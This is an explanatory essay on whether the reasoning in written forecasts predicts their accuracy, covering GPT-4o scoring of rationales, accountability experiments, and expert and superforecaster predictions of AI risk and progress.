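The researchers listed 60 patterns of reasoning and predicted whether each would go with higher accuracy, lower accuracy or neither. "Statistical reasoning", for example, means using past cases or data, and "simplification bias" means reducing a complex situation to a simple story. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o read each question, forecast and rationale, and rated every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The researchers dropped ten patterns that rarely appeared and used a regression to combine the other 50 into one score. They fitted the regression on four-fifths of the data, used it to score the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been scored.

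They registered their plan in advance. It fixed which rationales to include, how to measure accuracy, and the main comparison, between the new score and older text measures such as counts of certain types of words. This made it harder to search for an analysis that gave the result they wanted. The plan allowed for further analyses but did not specify them, so the results below on human ratings and track records are exploratory.

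The researchers measured the accuracy of each forecast by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of up to 11 preceding forecasts. They measured each forecaster's accuracy by averaging that person's standardised scores over a season.

| | Correlation with accuracy, new score | Correlation with accuracy, older measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts | .19 | .06 |
| Forecasters over a season | .51 | .39 |

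The new score explains about 4% of the variation in accuracy among single forecasts (the square of .19) and 26% of the variation among forecasters. Much of the difference is due to luck, which averages out over many forecasts.

GPT-4o's training data probably covered the events of 2011 to 2015, so the model might have favoured rationales that pointed to what happened. The researchers checked this with data from a later experiment, whose questions resolved in 2025, well after the training data ended. With the weights learned from the old tournament, the score still correlated .16 with the accuracy of single forecasts and .46 with the accuracy of forecasters, so memory can't explain most of the result.

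### Which patterns went with accuracy

For single forecasts, agreement between the rationale and the probability had the largest positive weight. A rationale that calls an event very unlikely, for example, does not agree with a probability of 40%. Extreme confidence and confirmation bias had the largest negative weights. Across forecasters, agreement again had the largest positive weight, followed by attention to how much time was left before the question closed. Oversimplifying had a negative weight, and so did looking only at the details of the case and ignoring past cases.

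Of the 36 patterns that clearly correlated with forecasters' accuracy (p < .001), 34 did so in the direction the researchers had predicted. One exception was complaining that a situation is too complex to forecast, which correlated with slightly higher accuracy (.12).

The weights are a poor guide to how to write a rationale, however. For single forecasts, calling an outcome inevitable or impossible had a positive weight, while extreme confidence had a negative one. These two patterns overlap, so one weight may be correcting for the other. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of rationales and had a small negative weight. Statistical reasoning appeared in 19% and had a positive weight close to zero, but it may still be useful, because other patterns on the list, such as ignoring past cases, partly measure the same thing.

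### Comparison classes and opposing views

Earlier researchers found similar signs of skill with simpler tools. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The 500 most accurate wrote longer rationales than the 500 least accurate, quoted outside sources more often, hedged more, and referred more to the past and less to the present and future. A statistical model given only the text correctly identified a forecaster's group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

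Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) found in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* that top forecasters used comparison classes more and gave more weight to opposing views. Their preprint, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, adds that better forecasters looked more to the past. Its example is a question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster speculated that Kim Jong Un acts up when he feels ignored, while another gave a starting point for estimating a frequency by noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017.

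The researchers distinguished two kinds of complexity. Dialectical complexity means weighing considerations that conflict. Elaborative complexity means piling up considerations that support the same conclusion. Suppose the question is whether a central bank will raise interest rates this year. An invented rationale with dialectical complexity might read:

> Inflation has risen for three months, which makes a rate increase likely. However, unemployment is rising too, and the bank has usually put jobs first. I put the chance of an increase at 55%.

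One with elaborative complexity might read:

> Inflation has risen for three months. Moreover, wages are growing fast, and two members of the board have called for an increase. I say 90%.

Both forecasters give several reasons, but the second has not looked for anything that might prevent an increase. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues expected only the dialectical kind to predict accuracy, because forecasters of world politics are more often overconfident than underconfident.

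Among 485 people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, accuracy correlated .20 with dialectical complexity, .18 with the use of comparison classes and .13 with a focus on the past. It correlated .11 with elaborative complexity, about the same as with the length of the rationale (.12). In 1,948 yearly records from the Good Judgment Project, accuracy correlated .32 with the use of comparison classes and .28 with dialectical complexity.

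These effects are small to medium, and software made the measurements by searching for telltale words. Among the 485 forecasters, the scores for comparison classes and for both kinds of complexity correlated above .70 with length, so they partly measured how much people wrote. The Good Judgment records and the 2026 study's data come from the same tournament, so the two results are not independent. In the 2026 study, dialectical reasoning had no weight in the combined score once the other patterns were included.

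Some forecasters had also ticked a box to report whether they had used a comparison class. These self-reports correlated .15 with accuracy, while the software's ratings of their rationales correlated .33, so in this case the text predicted accuracy better than the forecasters' own reports of how they had reasoned.

Hedging was a less reliable sign of accuracy. The two were associated among the 485 forecasters (.17) but hardly at all in the Good Judgment Project (.03).

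### What human readers rewarded

In the last season of the Good Judgment tournament, forecasters rated other people's rationales from 1 to 5 against a checklist of good forecasting habits. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues analysed 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each. The average rating correlated only .07 with the accuracy of the forecast, compared with .23 for the language-model score. Longer rationales tended to get higher ratings (the correlation with the square root of the word count was .62), but length was almost unrelated to accuracy (−.03).

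The comparison is not quite fair to the human raters, because only GPT-4o could see the probability each forecaster gave. It could therefore penalise a forecaster who gave 95% but explained it hesitantly. In the 2025 experiment, people rated how helpful they found each rationale, and their ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than GPT-4o's scores did (.19 against .16). When the researchers averaged over many rationales by the same person, GPT-4o's scores were the better predictor in both datasets, though the difference in the older one could be due to chance.

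### Ranking two arguments

A correlation of .19 is of limited help to someone who has to choose between two arguments. If the scores and the accuracy of forecasts both followed a normal distribution and had a correlation of r, the better-scored of two randomly chosen forecasts would be the more accurate one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

For r = .19, this chance is 56%. For r = .51, it is 67%, but that figure is for picking the better of two forecasters after reading at least ten rationales by each. Both figures are rough because accuracy is not normally distributed.

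The 56% probably understates how well the score identifies good probabilities. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 10%. The event fails to happen 70% of the time, and the second forecaster then gets the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.09. A perfect judge of reasoning would prefer the first forecaster and so would seem to be wrong 70% of the time. Someone comparing forecasts of human extinction wants to know which probability is closer to the true one. The link between reasoning and that kind of accuracy could be stronger than .19, but nobody can measure how much stronger because the true probabilities are unknown.

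The score was also much better at identifying bad forecasts than the best ones. The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. On average, forecasts in the lowest group had Brier scores 0.13 worse than the crowd's, while those in the third-lowest group were only 0.04 worse. Across the top three groups, accuracy improved by only 0.02. The superforecasters and AI experts who disagreed about extinction in the 2022 tournament presumably wrote few rationales as poor as those in the lowest group, so the score would probably be of little use in judging which side was right.

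One of the study's tests resembles ranking arguments on a single question. The researchers took the first 30 forecasts on each question, kept the 10 or 20 with the best-scoring rationales, and checked whether combining these gave a more accurate forecast than combining all 30. Selecting forecasts this way made little difference, especially when they were combined by taking the median, which already limits the influence of outliers. Choosing forecasters by their average score across many rationales worked better.

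### A sign of skill or a cause of accuracy

A good rationale may show that its writer is skilled without causing the writer's accuracy. People who care about forecasting may write more carefully, read more news and revise their numbers more often. Revisions can improve a forecaster's accuracy score for the season, though the researchers analysed only first rationales. The results for length fit this explanation. Longer rationales went with more accurate forecasters (.24) but not with more accurate single forecasts (less than .01), so length seems to indicate a forecaster's diligence.

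Comparing forecasts by the same person helps separate the argument from the person making it. Zong and colleagues did this with 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings. Their best model could tell an analyst's more accurate forecasts from the less accurate ones 64% to 71% of the time, depending on how extreme the cases were. The text therefore contained information about accuracy beyond who wrote it.

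However, that information may not have been about reasoning. The less accurate notes used more negative words, perhaps because companies in trouble are harder to predict. The researchers also measured error as a percentage of actual earnings, so a 10-cent miss is a 10% error for a company that earns $1 a share and a 100% error for one that earns 10 cents.

Hedging was related to accuracy in opposite ways in the two datasets. On Good Judgment Open, the better forecasters hedged more, but an analyst's more accurate notes contained fewer uncertain statements. Zong and colleagues suggest that skilled people express more doubt in general, while each person tends to be right when they feel sure. A reader who prefers the more cautious of two arguments could therefore be choosing the better forecaster or, if one person wrote both, the less accurate forecast.

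An experiment is a better test of cause. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability, and Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who received it with 199 who did not. The trained group wrote longer rationales and used more statistical reasoning, facts and recommended methods, even after adjusting for length. But the two groups were almost equally accurate, with average standardised scores of −0.12 and −0.13.

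With groups of this size, a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations could easily have gone undetected. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues had found that training was associated with a gain of 0.09 in the larger set of yearly records. Still, the training changed the rationales in ways that a rater would probably reward, without clearly making the forecasts better. If people learn to write what raters like, the link between explanation and accuracy could be weaker than in these tournaments, where most forecasters were not writing to be graded.

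### Explanations compared with track records

The 2026 study also compared rationales with other ways of identifying good forecasters. The correlations below are averages over three pairs of consecutive seasons, with 990 forecasters in all.

| Indicator | Accuracy of a single forecast | Accuracy over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | .13 | .70 |
| Making small revisions | .13 | .57 |
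| Language-model score of rationales | .16 | .55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | .09 | .52 |
| Older text measures | .05 | .43 |
| Length of rationales | .03 | .30 |

Track records were the best predictor of who would do well over a season, explaining 49% of the variation, compared with 30% for rationales. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, likewise describe past accuracy as the best predictor of future accuracy. For single forecasts, rationales were slightly better predictors, perhaps because a rationale is about the specific question, while a track record is the same for every question.

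For the whole-season figures, the researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they had answered, so part of the .70 may simply reflect active forecasters staying active. The model behind the .55 used the number of questions each person answered as well as the text of their rationales. Those rationales came from the same season as the forecasts it was predicting, whereas the track record came from the season before.

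Rationales are most useful when forecasters have almost no track record. Zong and colleagues ranked forecasters by the first rationale they wrote and, separately, by the score of their first forecast. Of the top 100 by rationale, 67 were in the more accurate half of all forecasters, compared with 62 of the top 100 by score. A single rationale therefore identified accurate forecasters about as well as a single scored forecast did, and it was available before the outcome was known.

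## What people do when they are judged on process

Most of the forecasters whose rationales predicted their accuracy were not writing for a grade. A researcher can measure process quality by counting how many old rationales have a feature such as a comparison class. But if a tournament awards points for that feature, forecasters may add comparison classes that played no part in their thinking, and the feature may then stop being a good sign of accuracy.

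Psychologists study this problem as one of accountability, meaning who must answer to whom, and for what. Under process accountability, people have to justify how they reached a judgement, and they lose nothing if it proves wrong. Under outcome accountability, they answer only for whether it was right. Hybrid systems judge people on both. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) gives an example from finance, where some firms pay traders more for higher profits but may dismiss a trader who makes "too much money" by breaking risk limits.

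### Why laboratory studies favoured process

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. In the early experiments, process accountability usually did better than outcome accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that process accountability improved calibration, and others found that it made people less likely to keep investing in a failing project. One explanation is that outcome accountability makes people anxious without telling them how to improve. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. Van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, found in an eye-tracking experiment that people made better funding decisions with a process focus than with an outcome focus.

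In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out two flaws in the early experiments. Participants who had to justify their process usually did not know what the evaluators considered a good one, so the safest course was to think the problem through from several sides. Real organisations tell employees what they want, and employees can meet a known standard without thinking much. The experimenters may also have treated the two groups differently. They often interviewed the process group about their reasoning, which suggests respect, while some outcome groups got only a cash bonus for good results.

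Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. In his account, people become more self-critical when they expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said. Few people who argue publicly about AI risk are in that position. Many have already published a probability, and they often know what their readers think.

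The benefit also seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which process accountability improved judgements when each clue added a fixed amount to the answer. It did not help when the clues interacted, as when two drugs are safe separately but dangerous together. AI risk is probably the second kind of problem, because the danger from a more capable system depends on how well people can control it.

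In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) found no benefit from having people explain their judgements in either kind of task. Participants learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from features such as leg length. Some had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgements well enough for another person to reproduce them. On new bugs, the average error of those who had to explain was 6.2 in both tasks, compared with 5.5 and 5.8 for everyone else, but the researchers found no evidence that this difference was real. All participants also earned money for accuracy, so the result mainly suggests that having to explain oneself adds little when people already have a reason to be accurate.

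### A ten-month experiment with forecasters

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a much longer test from the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project's tournament. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The researchers randomly assigned them to outcome, process or hybrid accountability, and to work alone or in a team. Everyone first took the same 90-minute course, which taught them to look for comparison classes, update their forecasts and review their mistakes.

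The researchers told the outcome group to be as accurate as possible, using any method they liked. They told the process group that only the quality of their forecasting process would count, so bad luck on a question could not hurt their score. For the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half came from four habits: how often people updated their forecasts, how many links they put in their rationales, how many news stories they opened on the site and how many longer comments they wrote. The researchers chose these habits because they had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years. They told the forecasters the general method but not which habits counted. The other half came from ratings by trained forecasters outside the experiment. These raters scored the comments from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for insightful use of the course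 material, without seeing the probabilities. About 11 people rated each comment.

The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored the averages with the doubled version of the Brier score.

| Group | Brier score of the average forecast | Readings of a comment that led the reader to revise a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

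The process group did worse than the outcome group by 0.23 standard deviations and worse than the hybrid group by 0.15. Both effects were small but statistically significant over 135 questions.

The gap between the outcome and process groups was smaller for individual forecasters, at about 0.018 Brier points, and it disappeared on another measure of error. Individuals in the hybrid and outcome groups were about equally accurate. When errors are squared, averaging a group's forecasts reduces its error by the variance among them. The larger gap between the averages is therefore weak evidence that people in the process group may have given more similar answers, as they might if they were all trying to follow the same guidelines. The evidence is weak because the researchers calculated the two gaps in different ways.

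Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on the earliest questions, but by the end of the season those in the outcome group were ahead by about 0.04, according to the researchers' model. Chang and colleagues think that people judged on results experiment more and learn which methods work, while people judged on process stick to the guidelines.

Feedback may explain part of the difference. The outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month, as questions resolved. The process group received a process score once a month and could see how questions had resolved, but did not get their Brier scores until the season ended. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being judged on accuracy from the effect of getting more precise feedback on it. A better way of scoring process might also have helped the process group.

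The process group's forecasts were worse even though the guidelines seemed good. In all three groups, people who reported using the guidelines more often were more accurate. The forecasters did not know which habits earned points, so simply adding links to raise their scores is unlikely to explain the worse forecasts. Rewarding people for following the guidelines may have made them follow the advice too literally, or spend time on explanations instead of on the forecasts.

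Forecasters of human extinction, however, cannot be judged on outcomes, so the more relevant comparison is between judging people on process and not judging them at all. In a separate part of the study, people with no accountability scored worse (0.411) than an outcome group that answered the same questions (0.282), a difference of 0.49 standard deviations. The process group, at 0.330, also did much better than the unaccountable group. This evidence is weaker, because the unaccountable forecasters joined by a different route and received neither training nor feedback. The training probably mattered little, since an untrained outcome group did as well as the trained one (0.269 against 0.277), but the feedback may have mattered a lot.

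The timing of the gap is also mildly reassuring, because the outcome group became more accurate than the process group as results came in, and no results will come in on extinction. Judging extinction forecasts on process may therefore reduce their accuracy only slightly, but the experiment gives no reason to expect a large improvement.

### Better at sharing what they knew

The process group did better at passing on what it knew. Readers revised their forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading one of its comments, about 29% more often than after reading one of the outcome group's. Across all groups, 85% of revisions made the reader more accurate, and the average improvement did not differ significantly between groups. At those rates, 1,000 readings would lead to about 90 better forecasts and 16 worse ones for the process group's comments, compared with about 70 and 12 for the outcome group's.

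Having to explain themselves made people more persuasive, but each change of mind improved accuracy no more than before. The extra persuasiveness helped here because most revisions were in the right direction. On a question where most of the shared arguments were wrong, it would spread the error faster. Nobody knows which case applies to AI risk.

### An untested bet

In the passage quoted earlier from *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers charged that US intelligence agencies were betting on their tradecraft standards without having tested them. They also described a test. Supervisors already rated how well analysts followed the standards, so the agencies could check whether highly rated analysts made more accurate judgements. They might not, for instance if supervisors gave better ratings to analysts they agreed with. The test would require analysts to state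 numerical probabilities, which the agencies had long resisted.

Defenders of process standards reply that agencies need standards they can apply before events unfold, because a manager has to decide today whether a report is good enough to send to the president. Judging analysts on results can also be unfair, and it can encourage them to stay with the consensus to avoid blame or to defend a bad forecast as merely early.

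People can game outcome measures too. Tetlock and Mellers recount that managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to produce steady growth. Managers of analysts could similarly raise accuracy scores by taking on easier questions.

The reply justifies having process standards, but they still need to be tested. An agency can use a standard today and check a year later whether the reports that met it were more accurate. The reply is stronger when the question is about extinction, but testing is less useful there because the standards could only ever be tested on other questions.

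### How to score well without reasoning better

Patil and colleagues describe the worry about "cosmetic compliance", in which people appear to follow a rule without changing their work. An analyst whose report must consider alternatives can satisfy the rule by adding a paragraph on one that nobody believes, even if the paragraph has no effect on the conclusion. Writing more is an even easier way to impress, as the ratings in the Good Judgment tournament showed.

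Caveats can also earn credit without improving a forecast. Analysts may add them to meet a standard for expressing uncertainty or to avoid blame. Tetlock and Mellers invent the example of a forecast that China might split into regional fiefdoms, but only if its leaders manage several trade-offs badly and global growth stalls for a long time. The forecast looks careful, but it gives no probability for the split or either condition, so almost nothing could prove it wrong. A useful caveat would change the probability or identify what would change it.

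Forecasters may also exaggerate for a cause. Someone who thinks that ignoring a real danger is far worse than raising a false alarm might state 10% while believing 2%. Brier scores penalise this on average, but only when outcomes are known. Without outcomes, a reader can catch the exaggeration only if the written reasons fail to support the number, and the forecaster can choose reasons that support it.

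Gaming harms a ranking when some people pad their rationales more than others. If everyone pads equally, the better rationales still rank highest. Suppose gaming adds as much variation to the scores as they had before, and this extra variation is unrelated to accuracy. The correlation between a rationale's score and its forecast's accuracy would then fall from .19 to .19/√2, or about .13. Given two forecasts, the chance that the one with the higher-scoring rationale is more accurate would drop from 56% to 54%.

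### When careful-looking text costs nothing

Until recently, it took effort to write a long rationale with statistics, cited experts and opposing arguments. Careful people were more willing to make that effort, which is probably one reason these features were associated with accuracy. Language models can now produce them in seconds. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people who relied heavily on a language model to write essays used more statistical arguments and expert opinion, and drew less on personal experience, than people who wrote unaided.

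Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of careful forecasters and 20% of careless ones discuss a comparison class. Finding one in a rationale then triples the odds that the writer was careful. If language models raise those figures to 95% and 85%, finding one multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. Omitting one becomes a slightly stronger sign of carelessness than before, so a checklist might still identify some bad arguments after it has stopped identifying good ones.

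Recent experiments suggest that readers often accept well-written explanations of wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded people of false answers to science questions. Feedback on the correct answers made people more wary of an unreliable assistant, but after four consecutive errors the assistant still persuaded them 61% of the time. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people with no experience of AI were most easily convinced by written explanations, whether or not the AI was right. Readers of a forecast about 2100 will not get the feedback that partly protected people in the first experiment.

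These studies measured whether people believed an answer, not how they rated the reasoning behind it, and a reader might admire an argument without accepting its conclusion. Ratings of AI-written arguments may not be reliable either. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates compared 180 pairs of legal arguments by language models and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. AI judges consistently found one model's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked that model last.

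Asking for an answer's weaknesses as well as its strengths may help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. People accepted more answers when they could read an AI's reasoning or explanation, but false trust was lowest when the explanation covered both strengths and weaknesses. This worked for questions with known answers, where a stated weakness could alert people to a real mistake. If forecasters learn that raters expect a section on weaknesses, they can have a language model write that too.

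A language model may also reason well, for example by finding a relevant comparison class and doing the arithmetic correctly. The argument then deserves credit, but it is weak evidence of the skill of the person who submitted it. Participants in the 2022 tournament wrote their rationales before AI chatbots were widely used, so their text is better evidence of their own thinking than similar text written today would be. But they were also trying to persuade one another, which gave them a reason to make their arguments look good.

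## Does skill on short-range questions carry over to AI risk?

The evidence linking good reasoning to accuracy comes mostly from questions about world politics that resolved within about a year. The fourth premise is that the link also holds for judgements about advanced AI.

Some of a good forecaster's habits should help on any subject, such as looking up how often similar things have happened, doing the arithmetic correctly and revising a forecast when news arrives. Crowds of forecasters also do well on a wide range of subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as forecast in all 12 domains, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

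Technology may also be easier to forecast than politics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, notes that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has followed regular trends, even though nobody can predict individual breakthroughs. A forecaster could try to extrapolate AI's abilities in the same way. But no similar trend exists for the chance of losing control of an AI system, because no such loss of control has happened on a scale that threatened humanity.

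### When experience teaches and when it misleads

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is quick and accurate and so practice improves judgement, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing, late or misleading and practice may add only confidence. His best-known example is a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor was infecting them by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and each correct prediction made him surer of his skill.

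Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman was known for studying experts' errors and Klein for studying their successes. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn its regularities. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters usually do not.

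Superforecasters earned their title in tournaments, where questions have clear answers that arrive within months. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cautions that such well-defined questions don't capture how messy real situations are. AI researchers also get quick feedback, but on questions such as whether a new training method works. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals can be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, so someone who is good at building AI may be no better than an outsider at judging its long-run dangers.

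Feedback on AI risk could even mislead forecasters. Someone who gives extinction a very low probability may grow more confident with each year that humanity survives, although even a century of survival would be only slight evidence for that forecast over one several times higher.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Very few long-range forecasts are old enough to check. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored some from 1988 and 1997, in which forecasters estimated the chance of certain changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose things that seldom change, such as national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of success.

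Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders, possibly because a nuclear programme takes years and leaves signs that specialists can learn to read, whereas borders often move when a state collapses unexpectedly. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where specialists had no advantage in the shorter-range forecasts.

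The researchers then asked how the comparison would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. So even after 25 years, the ranking of the two groups depended partly on a few events that could have gone either way.

The study shows that some expertise can last for decades, but it looked at states and weapons with long histories. A forecast made in 2022 about extinction by 2100 covers 78 years and a technology that does not yet exist.

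### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the medians of 0.38% and 3% for extinction from AI, was also meant to test whether short-range accuracy is related to long-range forecasts. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes its four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the combined teams debated and forecast again. Finally, participants could read another team's reasoning and revise their forecasts once more. The organisers paid for persuasive rationales and, on questions too distant to score, for predicting other participants'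 forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. The experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' figure was 20% and the superforecasters' was 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

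Karger and colleagues report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even though participants had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so their forecasts may have reflected a general sense of how fragile the world is as well as what they knew about AI.

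The format may explain some of the deadlock. Participants later recalled hastily written notes, large teams of anonymous strangers and waits of more than a week for a reply. The groups also differed in ways other than expertise. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that pays a lot of attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

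The numbers may be unreliable too. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Practised forecasters are probably less suggestible, but nobody has measured by how much.

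### What had happened by 2025

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. Among the superforecaster and expert groups, the most and least accurate were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

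But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extrapolating the trend.

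Both groups greatly underestimated progress in AI. Three of the questions were about standard tests of AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

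| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, we could multiply those ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four had largely the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models. If they count as one result, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

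Other results make the experts' advantage look less like special insight. Experts also expected more from climate technology than the superforecasters did, and progress there was disappointing. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The climate experts were a different group of specialists, but people who work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, which makes them look wise when it does well.

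AI experts have not always predicted AI progress better than forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two earlier contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning. In the first, forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. In the second, they underestimated progress again, but AI experts underestimated it even more.

### Accuracy and views of long-run risk

The institute also checked whether the participants who had been most accurate so far gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

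This result can't rule out a modest link between skill and beliefs about risk. With 169 participants, a correlation of up to about .15 in either direction could be chance. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected real skill, a true correlation of .30 would show up as .15.

Even if forecasting skill carried over perfectly to AI risk, track records could not yet settle this dispute. The most accurate participants were as divided as everyone else, so a government could not get an answer by following them.

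Asking more short-range questions might not help settle disagreements about AI risk. Tournament participants agreed more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. If worried and unworried people expect the same things to happen by 2030, what happens by then can't show which of them is right about 2100.

### Newer forecasts and the events of 2026

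The institute now surveys a standing group of experts and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, people at AI companies and policy specialists. They answer questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome, and the institute ties part of their pay to accuracy. In the early surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though experts expected slightly more progress.

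Events have already overtaken several of the panel's forecasts.

| Question | Experts' median forecast | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 97.6% on its hardest tier |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI |
| Longest software task an AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
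| AI beats superforecasters on the benchmark ForecastBench | 2030 | Roughly level |

The FrontierMath forecast, made in mid-2025, covered the three easier tiers. The 97.6% score, which QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), was on a revised version of the fourth tier. The software-task forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel made it in April and May 2026, and a new model had nearly reached the forecast figure before the survey closed. Task length here means the time a human expert would need to do the work.

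For ForecastBench, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives 2028 as the superforecasters' median forecast, two years earlier than the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that the comparison between AI models and superforecasters relies on superforecasters' predictions from 2024. But a direct contest in summer 2026 had a similar result. Ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI systems by a margin almost certainly within the range of chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

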